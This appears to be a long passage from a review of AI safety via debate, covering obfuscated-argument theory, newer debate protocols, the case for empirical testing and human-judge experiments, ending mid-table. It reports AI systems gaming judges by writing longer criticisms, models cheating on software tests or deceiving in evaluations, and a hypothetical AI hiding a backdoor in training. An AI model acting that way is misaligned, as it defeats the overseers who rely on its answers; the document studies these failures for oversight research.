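*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and three of his co-authors on the corrected theorem, replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her argument is more sensitive than $\rho$ allows, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last claim.

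For example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. If fewer than half actually are correct and support it, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least about a 26% chance of hitting a false one, even if he has no idea which they are. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, Bob would win by pointing out that one false claim would overturn her conclusion.

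With three rounds of splitting and $\rho = 4$, Bob catches a lie on average at least once every $4^3 = 64$ debates. After 300 debates on the same question, the probability that he has caught it is more than 99%. The full tree would have $99^3$, or 970,299, final claims.

This protocol handles the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question, not only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so training would have to keep adapting him to her.

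The assumptions about the world are much the same as before. Alice must have a stable argument and be able to answer all its subclaims, everyone must agree on how the subclaims combine, and the human verdict on the final claim counts as correct.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every split in a tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and all the final questions are different. To be right at least 95% of the time, a checker then needs at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ human judgements, where $d$ is the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is 58 judgements if $\rho = 4$, and 900,000 out of a million if each split needs all of its 100 subclaims.

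The new result shows that no protocol of this kind lets people check large, fragile arguments with little work, so theorists can no longer hope that obfuscated arguments exploit a weakness in one set of rules that better rules would fix. Any further repair has to use something more, such as some structure in human judgement or Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. The paper leaves both possibilities open, and Barnes's suggestion relies on the second.

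Protocols with a single prover have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that such protocols cannot work for every computation that relies on human answers. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Their main protocols therefore assume that a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. They suggest that people could often make a task robust by asking several judges each question and taking the majority answer. That would reduce random mistakes, but it would not make a long chain of reasoning stable. If three people judge each of 100 essential steps, two wrong answers out of 300 can still overturn the conclusion if they are on the same step.

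### Does winning the game teach the truth?

Theorems about debate usually take the judge's behaviour as given and establish which strategy wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that this is not enough to show what a model will learn, because training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. In the paper's setup, the debaters do not know in advance what will convince the judge. They learn only from the verdicts and never see the true answers.

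One example has a single yes-or-no question. The first debater chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If the first debater uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever the second debater says. If the first debater uses the other argument, the judge repeats whatever the second debater says.

Suppose training teaches the second debater to minimise its worst-case losses. A perfect opponent would beat it in every round whatever strategy it used, so all its strategies are equally good by that measure, and it may echo the first debater. A quarter of the time, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The judge then accepts the wrong answer in every round, and neither debater has any reason to change. If training instead penalises the second debater only for losses it could have avoided, it learns to disagree, and the pair make at most 1.5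 mistakes on average.

That change does not fix every case. In another example, opposed debaters can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds even with the better objective, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

Judges' errors can also lead to disproportionately many mistakes. The paper describes a problem on which cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train, if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in $k$ rounds on average, every strategy can be made to produce at least $1.5k$ mistakes. The error rate in debate may therefore never fall to the judge's error rate, whereas in standard online learning, where the learner sees labels for its answers, its error rate can eventually fall to the rate of errors in those labels.

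These counterexamples are worst cases with simple yes-or-no verdicts, and the paper does not estimate how often real training would resemble them. The theorems about prover-estimator debate still hold, but the counterexamples refute the general inference that if honesty wins a debate game, training two opponents to win it will teach them the truth.

### What the safety case leaves blank

The debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 shows how a developer might use a repaired theorem. One of its four main claims is that an AI system playing the debate game close to optimally will rarely be wrong. To defend this claim, they imagine a full examination of each question, in which the debaters lay out every possible argument and counterargument and simulated human judges rule on every path. This would take too much computation to run, and debate is supposed to reach nearly the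 same answers with much less.

The developer then has to show that debate matches the full examination and that the full examination gives true answers. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first claim, because the full examination would expose a flaw that two limited debaters miss. Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof of that claim and were optimistic that prover-estimator debate would provide one.

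Debate would match the full examination only approximately, so the developer also has to show that small changes in probabilities would not change the outcome. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support this stability assumption and left the space for evidence blank.

They identify other weaknesses that a proof about obfuscation would not remove. Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere, and a person who judges only a final claim would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Some truths may also be hard to argue for in steps. For instance, a researcher's sense of which experiment to run next may come from seeing many examples, and the AI system in the sketch is supposed to do research.

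Relying on the proof is also a risk, because it may contain an error. A developer who had relied on the faulty theorem in the early preprint would have had to revise the safety case.

### Where the doubt has moved

The repaired theorems shift much of the doubt from the protocol to the questions and models it is used with. Before 2025, a critic could say that a liar had a winning strategy against an equally able opponent. Now the critic has to argue that the questions people care about often lack stable arguments, or that models cannot find them. Nobody has proved or measured whether either claim is true.

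The new protocol still helps, because it is meant to return no answer when a question has no stable argument, and a missing answer is usually less dangerous than a false one that people believe. Theorists have also replaced a vague worry about fragile arguments with a number, $\rho$, that determines how much checking an argument needs.

But other assumptions remain besides stability. The soundness of prover-estimator debate depends on a Bob who exists in theory but whom training may or may not produce. The simpler 2026 protocol removes most of that difficulty, since Bob only has to analyse the structure of Alice's argument and choose at random. Both protocols still treat the human verdict as correct. If people consistently disbelieve claims worded in a certain way, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this.

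Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the optimistic possibility that all relevant problems are of two kinds. Some, like mathematical proofs, depend on every step, and debaters could write those in a formal language that a computer can check. The rest would depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence and have stable arguments.

Some important questions do not obviously fit either description. For instance, the claim that the 1,000-function program has no security hole depends on every function. A formal proof would settle it only if someone had first specified exactly what the program must never do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could supply enough tests to make a claim about code more stable. Tests are good evidence that a program usually works, but they may miss a hole that only an attacker would look for.

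A protocol that gives no answer to such questions satisfies its guarantee, but a developer who needs to know whether the program is safe has to find out some other way.

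## The view that only measured failures count

Researchers who run experiments on debate measure whether judges reach more accurate verdicts, or whether models trained with debate give more accurate answers. A theorem about honest play does not show whether debate improves answers to the questions people actually ask. The most extreme version of the experimental approach implies that a counterexample counts against a scheme only after someone has measured the harm.

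Julian Michael, Samuel Bowman and Jan Leike have all argued for testing oversight schemes in practice, but none of them goes that far.

### What supporters of testing believe

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael said that researchers should compare debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which an adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, addresses the judge without an opponent. He also wants judges to become more accurate as debaters get better at winning, since this would suggest that more training will help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported such a gain, of four percentage points.

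Michael acknowledged that debate had not helped on some other tasks and that models were not yet very good at debating or judging. He also doubted that fully successful debate would solve alignment, because an overseer who can check facts may still not know what the user really wants.

Bowman, who worked with Michael on debates between people, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) that their protocol seemed to "basically" work, but he described two ways it could fail. In his version, the judge should decide with confidence only after seeing a fully satisfactory argument, and should leave other debates unresolved. This version cannot help if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. Bowman noted that Irving and colleagues had aimed to handle such cases, and he thought theorists still had problems to solve before anyone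 could build what Irving's group had in mind. The protocol would also fail if judges had blind spots that practice could not remove.

Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that conceptual insights are "always on shaky ground if they aren't backed by mathematical theorems or empirical evidence". By this standard, a theoretical argument can count if a theorem backs it. He preferred recursive reward modelling, which is related to debate. In this scheme, AI assistants help people evaluate an AI system's work, and further assistants help people evaluate those assistants.

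Leike accepted that some wrong answers are much harder to refute than to give, but said it was unclear how much this mattered in practice. He suggested looking for a gap between the flaws a model can detect in an answer and the flaws it points out when asked for a critique. OpenAI had found a surprisingly small gap, though it did not shrink in larger models. In an Alignment Forum comment, Leike said he did not understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He had never seen a good reason to think that debate or amplification would scale indefinitely, and he did not expect the problem to block some of the most useful tasks, such as alignment research, for a while.

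Christiano partly agreed in the same discussion. He saw little sign so far that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems, but thought they were a large part of why the schemes would not scale indefinitely. He and Leike therefore disagreed less about the facts than their methods might suggest. Leike wanted a scheme that would last until AI systems could help with alignment research, while Christiano was looking for one that would keep working beyond that point.

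The teams that published experiments in 2026 also limit their claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge label answers correctly. They called this a narrower prerequisite of the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximates training by having models write many answers and favouring those the judge rates highest. It describes success in these tests as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

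### The argument for waiting

The strict view rests on three premises:

1. The cases in which a scheme fails may be rare among the questions people care about.
2. Where such a case exists, real debaters may not find the argument that exploits it.
3. A scheme does not have to be perfect, only better than the available alternatives.

If all three premises are true, developers have no reason to give up a useful scheme because of a counterexample that has never caused trouble. Each is plausible, but training can undermine the first two, and the third supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

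### How rare are the bad cases?

Leike's main reason for optimism was that checking work is usually easier than doing it. His example was papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper may take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees reviewing the same paper agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement also does not show that the committees were right. But Leike's broader point is reasonable, since people check bug reports, proofs and products they could not have produced themselves.

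Leike also cautioned that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Go programs that play far better than any human still lose to simple tricks designed against them. In his hypothetical example for alignment research, a malicious AI hides a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible approves the code.

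How often a bad case comes up depends on how the cases are picked. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's possible answers to a question would fool the judge completely, and the judge scores these slightly higher than honest answers. A model that picks an answer at random fools the judge 0.1% of the time. A model that writes several answers and submits the highest-scoring one fools the judge much more often.

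| Answers the model chooses from | Chance that it submits one that fools the judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The model does not need to intend deception, because picking the highest-scoring answer is enough. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. So even if a survey of ordinary answers shows that failures are rare, it may be weak evidence about a model that has trained against the judge.

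In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposed an experiment that partly addresses this. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, then show reviewers either the original or the flawed version at random, with or without help from an AI assistant. They count how often the reviewers find the flaw. This measures whether the assistance works even when nobody could otherwise tell if the original answer was right. But a member of the audience pointed out that reviewers might learn to recognise edited text, and Leike agreed that ruling this out could be difficult. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than those a model would produce after long training against the same reviewers.

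### Would real debaters find them?

Current models may be unable to build an obfuscated argument, or may never come across the strategy in training.

Debate training has already taught a model to win by exploiting its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A word limit stopped this. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way, but they regard their results as good news for debate overall.

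Writing at length is much simpler than building an obfuscated argument, so the experiment does not show that debaters would learn to build one. It does show that training can find an exploit that nobody planned. Simple exploits may also hide harder ones for a time, because training does not push a critic that wins by being wordy to learn anything subtler until developers limit its length.

An audience member raised this objection after Bowman's talk, asking whether training would teach debaters to hide their mistakes in people's blind spots. Bowman replied that he would use a small group of highly trained judges, and that early signs suggested truth tended to win even when both sides could make things up. He suspected that careful judges would eventually learn to avoid each fallacy if someone pointed it out often enough. But he said that "none of this works" if some weaknesses in human reasoning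 are too deep to fix.

Experiments with weak debaters also reveal little about what stronger ones would do. Suppose a researcher thinks obfuscated arguments are as likely to be harmful as harmless, and then runs an experiment in which none appear. If the debaters were so weak that the experiment had only a 20% chance of revealing a real problem, the researcher should still put the chance of harm at about 44%. If the experiment had a 95% chance of revealing one, that estimate should fall to about 5%.

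Arcadia Alignment had a milder form of this difficulty. It found no significant overall gain in accuracy from optimising the critic as well as the model that proposes answers. One explanation it offers is that it had not yet optimised the proposer enough for a better critic to matter.

Favourable evidence can also become outdated when training methods change. In 2022, Leike warned readers not to get carried away by good results from systems that were not yet smarter than people. In a later post, *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning showed several worrying signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, for instance, and OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations. He still thought alignment looked increasingly solvable.

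### Better than what?

Developers already train models on ratings from people and AI judges, and models learn to exploit both. If debate makes this harder, it may be worth using even if it sometimes fails. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without a critic became less accurate during training, while the one trained with debate largely kept its accuracy.

Leike was willing to accept a scheme that wasted some of what a model knows. If a program relied on a number being prime and the AI could give no evidence that it was, an assistant could point out the missing evidence and people would discard the program. They would sometimes discard good code, which is the loss of completeness that worried Barnes. Leike thought even a fairly large loss might be tolerable in alignment research, because an AI system doing that research does not have to compete with less safe products.

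This is a good argument for the practical claim, but it isn't enough for the safety claim, because a scheme can beat every alternative and still be too unreliable for a dangerous system. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others in which debate did best among four oversight games at a fixed gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the gap grew. Developers can also hold off on using a system for a task until they have a better way to check it. Leike himself wrote that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for a measured failure.

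### The simplex method

Computer scientists have often had to decide whether to keep using a method that fails in theory, and they were right to keep using the simplex method.

George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 for linear programming, which businesses use for tasks such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. The constraints on a plan define a shape with flat sides, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. The method starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better.

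For example, suppose the aim is to make $y$ as large as possible subject to

$$0\le x\le 1,\qquad \tfrac{x}{4}\le y\le 1-\tfrac{x}{4}$$

The corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac14)$, $(1,\tfrac34)$ and $(0,1)$. From $(0,0)$, the method could go straight to the best corner, $(0,1)$. It could also visit the other two corners first, because $y$ increases at each step. The equivalent shape with $n$ variables has $2^n$ corners, and the long route passes through all of them. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that, on suitably scaled shapes of this kind, Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge takes the long route. With 50 variables, that route has more than $10^{15}$ steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps per second.

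People kept using the simplex method because real problems of that size usually took a few hundred steps at most. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, never needs exponential time, but it was too slow in practice to replace simplex.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained in 2001 why the bad cases hardly matter. They let an opponent choose the worst possible problem and then added a small random error to each number in it. On average, the number of steps that a version of the simplex method then needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the inverse of the error's size. The bad cases depend on exact numbers, but real data on prices and demand contain small errors. The businesses that supply the data also gain nothing by making their own software slow.

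A similar worst case became dangerous once strangers could choose the data. Many programs store information in hash tables, which are fast unless too many entries land in the same place. This rarely happens with ordinary data, and programmers had long accepted the risk. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that an attacker could send entries chosen to land in the same place, and they overwhelmed a network security monitor using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides.

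### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures relied on it because signing a file's fingerprint is in effect signing the file. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share a fingerprint. SHA-1 was secure only as long as nobody could find two such files, known as a collision.

Finding a collision by brute force takes about $2^{80}$ computations. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed about $2^{69}$, roughly 2,000 times fewer. This was still so much computation that nobody produced a collision for another twelve years.

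In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which is called a collision. The work took about 6,500 years of computing time on ordinary processors and 110 years on graphics processors. The researchers estimated that renting enough computers for the more expensive phase would cost at least $110,000. By January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin estimated that a collision would cost about $11,000.

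In 2006 the US standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010, although on the strict view there was no reason to abandon the function until 2017. NIST had the better policy, because replacing a hash function in so much software takes years and the attack would only get easier.

### From a contrived scheme to a real one

Cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure by treating its hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that gives a truly random answer to each new question. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi described schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. They designed these schemes to fail, roughly by making them break when someone submits a description of the hash function. Many cryptographers saw little threat to normal schemes and continued to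 rely on random-oracle proofs.

The Fiat-Shamir transform of 1986, for example, relies on them. In many interactive proofs, the verifier sends the prover random challenges. Fiat-Shamir replaces these with the output of a hash function, so the prover can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this can fail for a standard type of proof that some developers were already using to show that a computer had run a program correctly. Whatever hash function the designers choose, a dishonest prover can construct a program and get the verifier to accept a proof of a false claim about its output. All previously known failures of Fiat-Shamir had involved proof systems designed to fail.

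This attack came 27 years after the contrived schemes, and it works only if the prover can choose how the program is written. Most widely used schemes with random-oracle proofs have not suffered a similar attack. So the 1998 result was a good reason to look for realistic attacks, but it did not show which schemes were unsafe.

Christiano discussed this kind of history when Wei Dai asked why cryptography's record did not make him more pessimistic about AI alignment. In Christiano's experience, theorists can usually describe hypothetical breaks of a practical security system quite easily. He thought people left such weaknesses in place mainly because they did not care enough about security to prioritize fixing them. If a system had received formal scrutiny before it failed, he expected that someone had probably already described the attack.

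If he is right, practical failures often follow warnings that people ignored. But theorists can find a hypothetical way to break almost any system, so finding one does little to show which systems will fail.

### Which side debate training falls on

These cases cannot show how often theoretical failures become practical, because they are famous for how they turned out. They do suggest checking whether someone who benefits from the failure can choose the input, and whether bad inputs are becoming easier to find.

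| Case | Who chooses the input | Cost of finding a bad input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex method | Users who want a fast answer | Low, but users have no reason to look | Little harm |
| Hash tables | Sometimes an attacker | Low once someone looked | Practical attack |
| SHA-1 | An attacker | Fell for 15 years | Practical attack |
| Fiat-Shamir | A dishonest prover | Unknown until 2025 | Practical attack on one type of proof |

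Most users of a debate system have no reason to ask about the factors of RSA-2048, but the debaters choose the answers and arguments, and training rewards them for whatever persuades the judge. On the first point, then, debate training is closer to SHA-1 than to the simplex method. It is probably closer to SHA-1 on the second point too, because more capable models and longer training runs should make winning arguments easier to find.

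Some differences favour debate. SHA-1 collisions had to exist, whereas nobody knows whether ordinary questions allow obfuscated arguments. The honest debater also gets better with training and can expose many tricks, though not a flaw that neither side can find. Training mostly reinforces what works often, so a debater that wins one debate in a million with an obfuscated argument will hardly learn to rely on it, whereas a forger needs only one collision. This is less reassuring if a model already intends to deceive its supervisors, since one success at the right moment might be enough.

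An explanation like Spielman and Teng's would make obfuscated arguments much less worrying, but it would have to show that they work only when the debaters' ignorance fits an unusually exact pattern, so that a little extra knowledge nearly always exposes the flaw. A little extra knowledge is not enough in the argument with ten rounds of splitting, because Bob has to pick the faulty branch 99% of the time at each split to find the flaw in 90% of debates.

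The risk is lower when people use debate without training the debaters to win. Elasky and colleagues tested debate this way, with models that followed instructions and received no reward from the judge. Their results are good evidence about the arguments models produce naturally, but Kenton and colleagues' experiment is more informative about arguments that training has selected.

Whether amplification rewards a model for exploiting its overseers' mistakes depends on how the model is trained. A model that only imitates the combined answers gets no reward for finding the mistakes that people are most likely to miss. If people and their AI assistants score its answers instead, training rewards it for finding answers that they score too highly.

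## What debates with human judges have shown

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people played the two AI debaters and the judge. Obfuscated arguments came up and caused the team real trouble, so there has been some human evidence of the problem from the start. But the team never measured how often such arguments fooled a judge, and the larger studies that followed were about other questions.

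### Physics questions at OpenAI

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates held in late 2019. People who understood a question well debated it before a judge who did not understand it. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. A judge who doesn't know this can easily come to believe the bubble matters.

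At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with judges' accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

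The team then replaced the statistical comparisons with a target, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the transcript. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so a small improvement over a baseline would not have satisfied them. The target was also quicker to check, which let them change the rules more often.

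Most of the early failures had causes other than obfuscation, such as dishonest debaters dodging questions. For example, when an honest debater asked about an iceberg of uneven density, the opponent claimed not to understand and asked a different question. The team responded with structured rounds, in which each debater makes two to four claims, the other objects, and the debate continues on one disputed claim.

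Dishonest debaters then began using ambiguous terms. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The remaining ice does displace more water, but the ice and its air bubble together displace no more than before. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step the opponent attacked. The team added cross-examination to stop this.

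### An argument its author could not fault

Barnes ran into the next problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, under which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She argued that one of the pipes had higher pressure and so should send the water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

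Barnes played both debaters, so the two sides knew exactly the same things, as the theory requires. The honest side also had the short perpetual motion argument, which a judge might have found more convincing. But Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to rule on one small claim, because they doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments against each other in a field they did not understand.

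### A false argument for every question

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each, the early splits didn't show which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without checking every claim.

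They compared these with honest arguments, including the two unfinished ones of around 30 claims each. In those two, the debaters' widest disagreement over a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To choose the figure nearer the correct probability, a judge must know whether that probability is above or below 98%. Where the debaters' figures were closer, the judge had to be even more precise.

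Another honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims, but only one branch had reached a final claim. Its author expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one particular claim, because the argument had been written without enough thought about which Wikipedia passages could be quoted. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part to cover gravity and the iceberg's buoyancy in both water and air.

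Many of the workers the team recruited through the website Positly were careless and gave poor judgements, which made the results harder to interpret. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition excluded people who might know the answer without the debate.

### What the team did not measure

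A reader asked whether other experts had seen the transcripts and tried to find the flaws. Barnes answered "Not systematically" and said she would be excited for people to run such experiments. She cautioned that people may be naturally bad at a strategy that AI models could use well.

Neither account of the OpenAI work includes figures for how often judges chose the wrong answer, with or without an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote that a dishonest debater can "frequently" create these situations, but gave no count. They provided constructed cases, which are good evidence that people can build such arguments in ordinary language but much weaker evidence of how often the arguments would win.

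The cases also support only limited conclusions because the team looked for problems that confuse smart judges and have no simple, decisive argument for the right answer. On other questions, an honest debater might more often have a short reply. However, the team did not choose the questions because they were easy to obfuscate, so it is still notable that the method seemed to work on all of them.

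It is also unclear how hard the flaws were to find, because the people who judged this had built the arguments themselves. A physicist seeing an argument for the first time might have spotted the mistake. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that obfuscation helped a dishonest debater much in free-form debates, where evasion and ambiguity were already available and easier to use.

The physics debates therefore support the premise that obfuscated arguments are available for a good share of questions, which is one of the premises a critic needs to refute the practical claim. They provide little evidence that judges would fail to discount such arguments, and none about whether AI debaters would learn to use them.

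### Debates about stories

Later researchers mostly used reading-comprehension questions, for which the debaters have a text that the judge has not read. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories.

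Julian Michael's team got a better result in 2023 with stronger debaters. As he recounts in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired half of New York University's debate team to argue before judges who had not seen the story. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Michael cautioned that the experiment covered only one kind of task.

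In 2024, Akbir Khan and others used language models as debaters in the same kind of task. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. This is the most encouraging of the three results for debate, because selecting for persuasion could have favoured dishonest debaters but favoured honest ones.

But a debater who has read the story can usually refute a false claim by quoting a passage. In the pipe debate, Barnes had nothing similar to point to. Experiments with a hidden text give the honest debater the advantage that an obfuscated argument is meant to remove, so they test whether debate can pass on information that one side has and the judge lacks.

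### COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft

Two later studies tested whether debate can correct people who start with the wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either of them.

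Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancy sessions. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and by 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate mainly protected judges from bad advice. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

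Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, some participants believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded early research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

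Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start well below 50%. Random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points, about half of the improvement.

In another experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% beforehand to 58.4%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Groups whose members voted after reading a debate did better. The most accurate voting rule raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other added nothing to what people had learned from reading it.

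### Trusting the model instead

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, people usually consult an AI system because it is right more often than they are. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared two simple oversight methods with an adviser that gave the answer it considered correct, and found that neither method had an overall advantage over the adviser.

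The main experiment had 106 participants, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer. That group got 73% right and the others got 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

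An earlier experiment with 192 people came closer to debate. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also read one argument for each possible answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the rest 69%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, and they say little can be concluded from their results about stronger oversight schemes.

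They also knew of no published test in which any such scheme with human judges had beaten a leading model that simply argued for what it believed. Debate might have trouble passing that test on the questions about new technologies. When Carro and colleagues put those questions to five commercial models with no debate and no instructions about what to believe, the models got between 84% and 93% right, compared with 57.6% for the human judges after a debate. But deferring to a model is useful only while the model is honest, and debate is meant to supervise models that may not be.

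In the legal and medical experiment, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This is relevant to obfuscated arguments because many participants took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that they had "no choice" but to lean towards the AI because it was usually right.

A judge who becomes more confident with each correct claim would trust an obfuscated argument too much, because nearly every claim in it is correct. Finding a few correct claims is almost as likely in a large false argument as in a true one.

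### Tricks the judges missed

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) staged debates about detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. To give one side a dishonest advantage, the researchers then rewrote its speeches to use technical jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case that might stick in the judge's mind.

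Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but the study had too few judges to establish an effect for any one of them.

Only 30% of judges who saw a rewritten debate identified the side that was using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is relevant to the premise that judges would fail to discount obfuscated arguments. Most judges missed tricks that were visible in the text, so a judge is unlikely to do better with a flaw that neither debater can find, although a judge could learn to distrust any argument that looks too complicated.

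The size of the effect is weaker evidence about AI debaters in general, because Liu and colleagues told the models which tricks to use and kept a rewritten debate only if it switched at least one of six AI judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the other. They did not study whether debaters would learn such tricks in training.

They also found that judges chose the right suspect 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, for an average of only a little over 50%. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

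### Why higher accuracy does not answer the counterexample

An experiment can test for obfuscated arguments only if the debaters are able to make them. Four features of each experiment matter most.

| Questions | Could the argument be large? | Could both debaters miss the flaw? | Did anyone have a reason to hide flaws? | Could the judge see evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
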